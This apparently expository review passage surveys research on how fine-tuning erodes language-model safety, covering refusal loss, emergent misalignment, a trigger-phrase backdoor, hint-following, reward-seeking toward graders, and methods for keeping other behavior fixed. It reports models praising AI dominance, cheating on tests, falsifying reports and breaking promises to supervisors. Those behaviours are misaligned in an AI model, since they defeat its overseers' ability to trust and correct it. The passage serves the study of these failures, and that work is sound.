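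Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, compared datasets on two small models. They trained either all the parameters or only LoRA's small added matrices, and another language model scored responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
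| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

Two of the LoRA runs on Llama-3.2-3B left the harmfulness score essentially unchanged, although Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Fine-tuning on the same 100 mathematics problems made one model much more harmful but not the other, so the data alone doesn't determine the outcome. The datasets also used different prompt templates, which may explain some of the differences between their effects.

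### Training examples that resemble compliance

One explanation follows from the kernel formula. If a harmless example and an answer to a harmful request have similar gradients, training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. The gradients can be similar because, for instance, training on either one teaches the model to comply with an instruction.

The selected Alpaca examples in the table support this explanation. Earlier researchers had picked them by matching gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With full fine-tuning, these examples also damaged the two newer models more than random examples did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score rose to 3.70 with the selected examples and to 1.76 with random ones.

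Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly and then trained it on its own answers. Its harmfulness rose far less than with the datasets' original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. A model learns little from its own samples, because the gradient of their log-probability averages zero if they come from the model's full distribution. The questions and training procedure were the same in both cases, so the content or style of the original answers must have caused most of the increase in harmfulness.

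But overlap with particular examples can't be the whole explanation, since random examples also do damage, as *DataShield* (2026) confirms for several models. Guo and colleagues tested this directly. They ranked Alpaca examples with two published gradient-based methods and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. The shares of unsafe responses, in percent, were:

| Starting model | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 | Random |
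|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| Extra safety training, 256 examples | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| Extra safety training, about 10,000 examples | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Guo and colleagues say that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all do comparable damage, but they give no figures for the high-conflict examples. The low-conflict examples did less damage than the random ones in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points, so "comparable" is a loose description. Still, the low-conflict examples raised the share of unsafe responses above 50 percent every time. Choosing examples with little conflict therefore reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it, at least with this training procedure and these measures of conflict.

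### How curvature could bend the path

Springer and colleagues try to explain damage that the first gradient doesn't predict. They observe that refusal seems to depend on a small number of directions among a model's billions of parameters. A random update would barely move the model along them. If 10 directions out of a billion matter, on average only one part in 100 million of the update's squared length lies along them. They propose that training may start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then turn toward them.

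They measure harm as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' responses to safety prompts, assuming that the original responses are ideal. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the harm is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change alters the responses most. Let P be the projection onto the top d of these directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of rates at which that gradient changes as the parameters move. With very small steps, the change after training time t is

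Δ(t) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³.

The theory assumes three conditions:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d-th largest eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to at most ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the turn in the path does have such a component, so ‖F^(1/2) P H g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

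The first theorem gives the cost of entering the sensitive directions:

harm ≥ ½ ‖F^(1/2) P Δ‖² − O(‖Δ‖³).

A movement of length δ within them therefore costs at least an amount proportional to λδ², as long as the total change is small enough. The second theorem says that training does enter them:

‖F^(1/2) P Δ(t)‖ ≥ (γ/2) t² − εt − O(t³).

Springer and colleagues combine the two to conclude that early in training, harm grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the length of a short run would then multiply the lower bound on harm by 16.

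A two-parameter model shows the mechanism. Its output on the training input is a(1 + s), the target is 1, and both parameters start at 0. Refusal depends only on s. The first step raises only a, because s has no effect on the output while a is 0. Once a is positive, raising s also brings the output closer to the target, so training raises both. Early in training, s is about t²/2 at time t, so if harm is ½s², the harm is about t⁴/8. Training ends with a at about 0.79 and s at about 0.27, although a = 1 and s = 0 would fit the example equally well.

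This can't happen to z in the least-squares form of the running example, where the gradient never leaves the span of the training inputs.

### Testing the curvature explanation

The second theorem is uninformative early in training because its lower bound is negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ. (The proof in the paper's appendix multiplies ε by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue, which changes this threshold.) Before then, the small overlap that the second condition permits can matter more than the curvature. When it does, overlapping gradients explain the early damage better.

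A real training run may end before it reaches the threshold. Training time is the step size times the number of steps, so 1,000 steps of size 0.00002 last 0.02. The bound would become positive within that time only if γ were more than 100 times ε. Developers also usually train with AdamW, which doesn't follow the path the theorem describes.

The step from the two theorems to the fourth-power law has a more serious gap. Total movement grows in proportion to t, so the error term in the first theorem is of order t³. For small t, this is larger than t⁴ and can cancel the predicted harm.

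The three conditions can hold even when fine-tuning does no harm. Suppose that refusal depends only on a point's distance from the origin of a plane, and that the fine-tuning loss depends only on its angle. Starting at (1, 0), training with very small steps moves the point around a circle. The first step is perpendicular to the direction that affects refusal, and the path then bends in that direction, toward the center. All three conditions hold, with ε = 0 and a positive γ, but the distance never changes, so neither does refusal. A version of the result in the appendix rules out this example by also requiring the sensitive directions to turn slowly, but the main result has no such requirement.

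Springer and colleagues also mostly assume the conditions rather than test them. They found that a few eigenvalues of an approximate Fisher matrix were much larger than the rest, as the first condition requires. But they estimated each matrix from only 100 safe responses, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so part of this concentration is due to the small sample. They didn't measure the curvature coupling, which they say would take too much computation for models of this size.

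*SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, cites a finding that safety and capability updates are not linearly separable. If this is correct, ordinary fine-tuning may overlap with the sensitive directions from the first step, and the second condition would fail.

Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the total change in the weights, instead of calculating the coupling. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. But it didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples, which were among the most damaging, from the harmless datasets. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA changes the model's main directions, or that its restricted updates make curvature more important.

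Even a perfect overlap score would support only the first theorem. It would show that fine-tuning changed the weights in sensitive directions, but not whether the path turned toward those directions or the first gradient already pointed there. Researchers would have to follow the parameters during training to tell which happened. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how parameters drift toward dangerous directions during harmless fine-tuning, but drift alone doesn't show that curvature caused it. Paths may bend in nonlinear models, but no experiment here shows that bending causes the loss of refusal or that harm grows as the fourth power of time.

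### A refusal signal that no longer controls the output

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harmful requests mostly intact but disrupts the later computation that turns that representation into a refusal. They call this computation safety routing.

The researchers took the model's internal state just before it wrote the first token of its answer and decoded each layer's output into word scores, as if that layer were the last. In the safety-trained model, the score for refusal words rose through the late layers and overtook the score for words that begin a compliant answer. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 examples, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed ahead.

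In another experiment, copying only the final layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 percent of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model computes its output directly from that state. Copying it therefore transfers most of the safety-trained model's output, wherever the damage occurred.

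Guo and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals in each layer. Safety training had lowered it by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 examples then raised it 11-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a set of science questions. They think refusal breaks so easily because of this sharpening.

The rise in measured curvature could equally be a result of the break. The matrix is built from the gradients of refusal responses, which shrink as the model becomes more confident in refusing, just as the gap G does in Ren and Sutherland's decomposition. If fine-tuning makes refusals less likely for any reason, these gradients grow, and so does the measured curvature.

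The strongest evidence that the representations survive fine-tuning is how easily refusal returns. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, 10 safety examples brought unsafe responses back to 0 percent. Starting each response with a refusal phrase cut the share of unsafe responses from 86 to 35 percent in one model and from 60 to 2 percent in another, without changing any parameters. This second result is weaker evidence of what the model still represents, because the phrase makes a refusal the natural continuation. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* found that the loss on harmful content kept its geometric structure after fine-tuning, which also suggests that training had shifted safety behavior rather than erased it.

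The routing account is compatible with the other two. It describes which part of the computation fails, while overlapping gradients and bending paths could explain why ordinary training changes that part.

### How large the loss is under controlled conditions

Much of the disagreement about the size of the effect comes from training settings. Guo and colleagues' results for the standard models show how much the method matters. Unsafe responses and accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, are both in percent:

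| Model and method | Unsafe: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

With LoRA, training on 100 examples slightly reduced the share of unsafe responses. Full fine-tuning on the same examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by almost 14 points, and using 5,000 examples brought the score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A developer who checked the model's general abilities would probably reject it. Full fine-tuning therefore damaged the model's general abilities as well as its safety, although safety declined more.

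*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Dolly, 16.0 percent of its responses were unsafe. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and related settings reduced this to 4.6 percent and raised the model's score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. The choice of data also mattered, since training on two samples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, led to unsafe responses in at most 0.2 percent of cases. Across the paper's runs, models whose weights moved further from their starting values tended to be less safe.

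Tuning didn't work equally well on every model. Unsafe responses fell from 63 to 13 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49 to 18 percent for Phi-3, but these models also did worse on harmless prompts, by about 9 and 5 points. The figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat come from keyword matching, which counts a response as safe only if it contains a standard refusal phrase. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method undercounts refusals from fine-tuned models because their style changes. Some of the original 16 percent of responses counted as unsafe may therefore have been refusals with different wording.

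Developers also have a reason to choose riskier settings. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates. The higher rate usually gave better accuracy on the task, but it also caused a much larger loss of safety on most tasks. Mistral-7B, which had the weakest safety training of the three, lost a substantial amount of safety even at the lower rate.

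The best-controlled study found little loss in larger models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA on four models and chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on each new task, as a developer would. They then asked 1,840 unsafe questions, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, flagged the following percentages of responses:

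| Model | Before | Mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Apart from one result for Qwen3-8B, the two 8-billion-parameter models stayed within 3 points of where they started. Qwen3-4B began with a high harmfulness rate and became safer on three of the four tasks. Harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, so a study that stops after one epoch can report a larger loss of safety than a fully trained model would have.

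The two very high values for multiple-choice science are mostly measurement errors. These models had learned to answer with a single letter, and they often answered unsafe questions the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of responses alongside any safety score.

The choice of test can even reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. Results also depend on whether researchers count harmful responses or failures to refuse, since a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving dangerous help. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on Alpaca, the models complied more often than they gave harmful answers. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, which may partly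 explain why they found a loss of safety in every case.

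## Why narrow training can select a broad change in behavior

Fine-tuning examples from a single domain often fit more than one rule. If every example is code with a hidden security flaw, a model can fit the data by learning to write flawed code or by learning to harm the user in any task. No example shows how the model should answer a question about history or money, so the data don't rule out the second, broader change, which training produced in several experiments.

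### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised the idea of AI dominating humans, and others gave dangerous advice. Misaligned answers, meaning hostile or harmful ones like these, made up about 20 percent of responses to eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6 percent of responses to a broader set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

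Three control conditions narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers.
- The same was true of models trained on the insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests accepted many more such requests than the insecure-code models, but were much less likely to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

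The classroom control is the most informative because the code is the same, but supplying it helps the user, so the examples no longer fit the rule "harm the user". The last control separates emergent misalignment from the loss of refusal that training on harmless data can cause.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present. Its training data included examples with and without the trigger, so it could learn to limit the behavior to prompts containing the phrase. But all the examples were about code, and the model's misalignment extended to other subjects.

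### How large and how general the effect is

Most answers from the insecure-code model were ordinary, and the higher of the two rates comes from selected questions. The effect also varies between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers to the same eight questions only about 5 percent of the time.

The rates also depend on the judge and the thresholds. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. But with the same judge, almost no answers from the models trained on secure code met these criteria, so a harsh judge alone can't explain the difference.

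Turner, Soligo and colleagues obtained larger effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned, about 99 percent were coherent, and the effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. But this advice is closer to the test questions than code is, since both involve open-ended conversation, so the higher rates are weaker evidence of transfer between distant domains. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* addresses this problem by distinguishing levels of generalization.

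The training data need not contain bad advice or bad code to cause broad misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing requests in a narrow area, such as cybersecurity, can also cause it.

The model's state before fine-tuning matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations alone partly predicted how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterward. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, as one would expect if the two kinds of prompt share parameters that training changes.

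### Training the narrow solution directly

A language model can learn to give bad medical advice without misbehaving much on other subjects, but training doesn't necessarily produce this narrow solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed this in work first published as *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and added a KL penalty that kept its responses on other subjects close to those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. Without the penalty, training produced a model that misbehaved on other subjects too.

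They first scaled the parameter change of each solution up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples. For a given size of change, the broad solution had the lower loss, so it could reach the same loss with a smaller change. They then added random noise to both solutions, and the narrow one's loss rose faster. Finally, they continued training the narrow solution without the penalty, and it drifted toward the broad one.

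The drift shows that the two solutions were not exactly tied. If the narrow solution had been a minimum of the medical loss, the average gradient there would have been zero. The objective itself therefore explains part of the preference for the broad solution, and implicit bias can explain only the rest.

The comparison also covers only the narrow solutions found with one kind of penalty, and others might be closer to the starting point. Zhang and colleagues looked for alternatives by varying the learning-rate schedule. According to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, none of the 29 schedules they tried combined a similar or lower training loss with better broad alignment. Such a solution could still exist, because the search used only one model, one training domain and one starting point.

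### Near in parameters, far in behavior

A two-parameter model shows why the solution nearest the start can be the broad one. Let n be a parameter that affects only medical answers and b one that affects all answers. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is

n + 3b for medical questions and 3b for all others.

Both parameters start at 0, and training requires a harmfulness of 1 on medical questions. Many solutions fit exactly, including:

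| Solution | n | b | Distance from start | Harmfulness elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Broad only | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Nearest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.9 |

Gradient descent on squared error reaches the solution nearest its starting point. That solution makes answers to other questions 90 percent as harmful as answers to medical questions, even though no training example covers those other questions. The kernel formula gives the same result. The kernel between medical and other questions is 9, and the kernel between medical questions and themselves is 10, so the other answers change 9/10 as much.

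The result depends on b's coefficient of 3. If it were 0.1, the nearest solution would raise harmfulness elsewhere by only about 0.01. In a language model, pretraining determines how strongly each direction affects the output. Human writing contains many consistently malicious characters, so a pretrained model probably already has a compact way to represent them. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites a study that found an "evil persona" feature, an internal signal strongly active in misaligned models. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad direction affected predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did.

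Staying close to the starting point in Euclidean distance can therefore favor the broad change, because the parameters may need to move less along a direction that affects many outputs at once. In the example, a penalty on the distance from the start would keep the ratio of b to n at 3 to 1. A strong enough penalty would reduce the harm elsewhere, but only by fitting the medical examples less well.

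The toy model also explains the drift back to the broad solution. At n = 1 and b = 0, the squared error is zero, so neither n nor b changes. But a language model's loss usually still has some gradient left, and any remaining gradient toward harmful medical answers would change b three times as fast as n.

### Following hints that are often right

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a broad habit when the reward concerns only a narrow skill. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait score of each response is fixed, the average trait level changes by exactly

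Cov(ω, s).

The covariance rule for KL penalties is a special case of this equation, and in both, a trait can spread without causing the reward. The equation is an identity, so it always holds. We can use it to calculate how much a trait will spread once we know the update, but not to explain why training favored the responses it did.

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hint was correct in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of prompts, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than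 when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

When at least half of the training hints were correct, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes.

When hints are correct half the time, a model that follows them gets half the maximum reward, while one that does the arithmetic can get all of it, so the two policies are not equally rewarded. Following hints still beats guessing among four options, and it was probably easier for a small model to learn than arithmetic. Training can therefore select a broad habit even when a better policy exists.

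### Pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's responses. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, "do what the developer wants" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behavior and the same reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had learned the first or the second. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior.

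They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning models on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. They then measured how much the copies' coding styles differed. They had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early tests, models told about only one party's wishes often assumed that the others shared them.

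The researchers tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target, except that the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. The unmodified model already leaned toward the grader, so comparing two versions of a model gives better evidence than measuring one.

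The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned models to cover every combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more in all three of its pairings. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

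A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The percentages of broken promises were:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

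The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion changed that rate little, while learning that it rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. A similar gap appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Training that directly rewards cheating on tests has a related effect. Højmark and colleagues compared two models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

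Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined both explanations and concluded that neither adequately accounts for the results. The small changes in the pairings without the grader support this conclusion, since better absorption should have widened those gaps too. However, the increase was clear on short Python problems and the promise task but mixed on two other evaluations.

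The result may not extend to other training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may not have become reward-seeking. Alternatively, the method requires a model to have a concept of its grader that matches the documents, and Olmo 3 may lack one.

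### Why varied training could favor general strategies

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues try to explain such trends with trait selection decomposition, their mathematical framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report tests of it in several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

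The policy gradient formula shows how this can happen. Suppose training is divided equally among N environments. In each one, the model succeeds by a local skill with probability ℓ or by a general strategy with probability g, and both earn a reward of 1. Each local skill has its own logit, while the general strategy has one logit that all the environments share. A local skill is then reinforced in only 1/N of the training, so

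d/dt log(g/ℓ) = (1 − r̄)(g − ℓ/N),

where r̄ is the average reward. With one environment, this is the rich-get-richer rule for two tied answers. With more, the general strategy gains on the local skills whenever g is larger than ℓ/N. If it starts at 1 percent and the local skills at 10 percent, it loses ground with fewer than 10 environments and gains with more than 10.

In this model, a general strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a toy model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities. Starting probability also matters in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what training reinforces.

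The calculation assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly and succeeds as often as the local skills do. It applies to any general strategy, including careful reasoning and doing what the user asks. If graders always reward what users want, training on varied environments strengthens "please the user" as much as "please the grader", and whichever starts out more likely extends its lead. Pleasing the grader gains an advantage over pleasing the user only in environments where the grader rewards something that users don't want.

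## Methods for keeping unmentioned behavior fixed

Developers often add a requirement to training that the model's other behavior stay the same. They penalize changes to the parameters, restrict which changes are possible, or hold the model's outputs steady on prompts outside the new task.

### Penalties on parameter changes

The simplest penalty is the squared distance from the pretrained parameters θ₀, which turns the training loss L into

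L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero instead. For image networks, *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) reported that pulling toward the pretrained weights worked much better. In the least-squares form of the running example, any optimizer that fully minimizes the sum with a very small λ ends close to (0.4, 0.6, 2), the solution nearest the start. The penalty thus adds gradient descent's selection rule to the objective. Like that rule, it treats all parameters alike, which is a weakness because some affect far more behavior than others.

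Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), gives each parameter its own weight:

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_k (θ_k − θ₀,k)².

Here F_k is the Fisher information of parameter k,

F_k = E[(∂ log π(y | x)/∂θ_k)²],

averaged over prompts x from a reference dataset and the model's own responses y. If F_k is large, a small change in θ_k noticeably alters the responses to those prompts. In practice, developers usually square the gradients of the loss on existing text instead. In their comparison of pretraining optimizers, Li and colleagues estimated F from 100 batches of web text like that used in pretraining.

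These values are the diagonal of the full Fisher matrix, which is far too large to store for a language model. Without the rest of the matrix, EWC's penalty doesn't account for how parameters interact. Suppose a protected output equals u − v. Raising both parameters by 1 leaves it unchanged, while raising u by 1 and lowering v by 1 changes it by 2, but EWC penalizes both moves equally.

The reference data matter too. Take the earlier two-parameter model of emergent misalignment, in which training sets the harmfulness of medical answers, n + 3b, to 1 and leaves that of other answers, 3b, open. If we use the squared derivatives of harmfulness as the Fisher information, very weak penalties lead to these solutions:

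| Penalty | n | b | Harmfulness elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| EWC, measured on medical questions | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| EWC, measured on other questions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

EWC finds the narrow solution only if the developer measures importance on the questions that need protection.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared the plain and Fisher-weighted penalties on Llama-3.2-3B in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. They fine-tuned the model on school mathematics and measured retention on three tests of common sense and science. Without a penalty, the model scored 60.9 percent on the retention tests and 24.8 percent on mathematics. A strong plain penalty raised the retention score to 65.7 percent but cut the mathematics score to 18.4 percent. A Fisher-weighted penalty gave 64.9 and 24.0 percent, retaining nearly as much while lowering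 the mathematics score far less. With weaker penalties, the two methods performed about equally.

The researchers estimated the Fisher information from the same three datasets they used to measure retention, which favors the method. Estimating it from just one could still protect performance on the others, but using all three worked best.

### Freezing layers and low-rank adapters

Developers can also freeze some layers and train the rest. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained the model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before training. Training only the attention layers left accuracy on these old facts at 93.1 percent, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers,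 which process each token separately, gave 78.2 percent accuracy on the old facts and 94.1 percent on the new ones, about the same as training every layer.

Freezing the feed-forward layers therefore protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach only a format or style. It doesn't keep the model's behavior fixed in general, since every output still depends on the attention layers.

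LoRA adds its small trainable matrices to each frozen weight matrix W₀ as a product:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, then B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain less than 1 percent as many numbers as W₀. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. But as Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the product BA can alter every entry of W. The layer's output stays the same for any input x with Ax = 0, but nothing in the training loss ensures that important old inputs meet this condition.

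*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA preserved earlier abilities better than full fine-tuning when models were trained on code. After instruction tuning, average scores on those abilities were 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. On mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning. In one setting of *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA forgot more and learned less than full fine-tuning, with average accuracy outside the new subject falling by 6.0 points, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning.

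### Projecting updates away from stored knowledge

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, is a method for changing individual facts in a language model. It treats a feed-forward weight matrix W as a memory that converts a key, representing a subject and relation, into a value, representing the answer. The keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia form the columns of a matrix K₀. Some eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ have an eigenvalue of zero, which means that none of the stored keys has a component along them. If these eigenvectors are the columns of U, the projection is

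P = UUᵀ, with K₀ᵀP = 0.

AlphaEdit replaces each proposed update Δ with ΔP, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The stored keys keep exactly the same values for any Δ. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely zero, so AlphaEdit keeps every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate.

In the running example, suppose the developer stores the input (0, 1, 1), whose prediction plain gradient descent raises from 2.3 to 2.6. With the same projection, every step is in the direction (1, 0.5, −0.5), and training ends at (0.5, 0.5, 1.8). The stored prediction stays at 2.3, but z falls from 2 to 1.8, which changes the prediction for inputs the developer did not store, such as (0, 0, 1). Plain gradient descent would have left z at 2.

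Later work casts doubt on how much the projection contributes in practice. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's default projection removes only a few dozen directions in a layer of Llama-3-8B, and that disabling it barely changed the results. Most of the protection came from AlphaEdit's separate penalty on the size of the update. Removing more directions protected neighboring facts better but made edits less successful, because storing the new facts required some of the removed directions.

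Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's high success rate after 2,000 edits, but in Llama3-8B the score for leaving neighboring facts unchanged had already fallen from 89 to 69 percent. After 5,000 edits, the success rate had fallen from 99 to 49 percent, and around the same point the model's score on a test of when to refuse requests also dropped sharply. In GPT-J, an older model, the success rate was back at 98 percent by 10,000 edits, but the researchers could not tell whether this recovery was genuine. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 even with 2,000 edits, possibly because their layers are structured differently.

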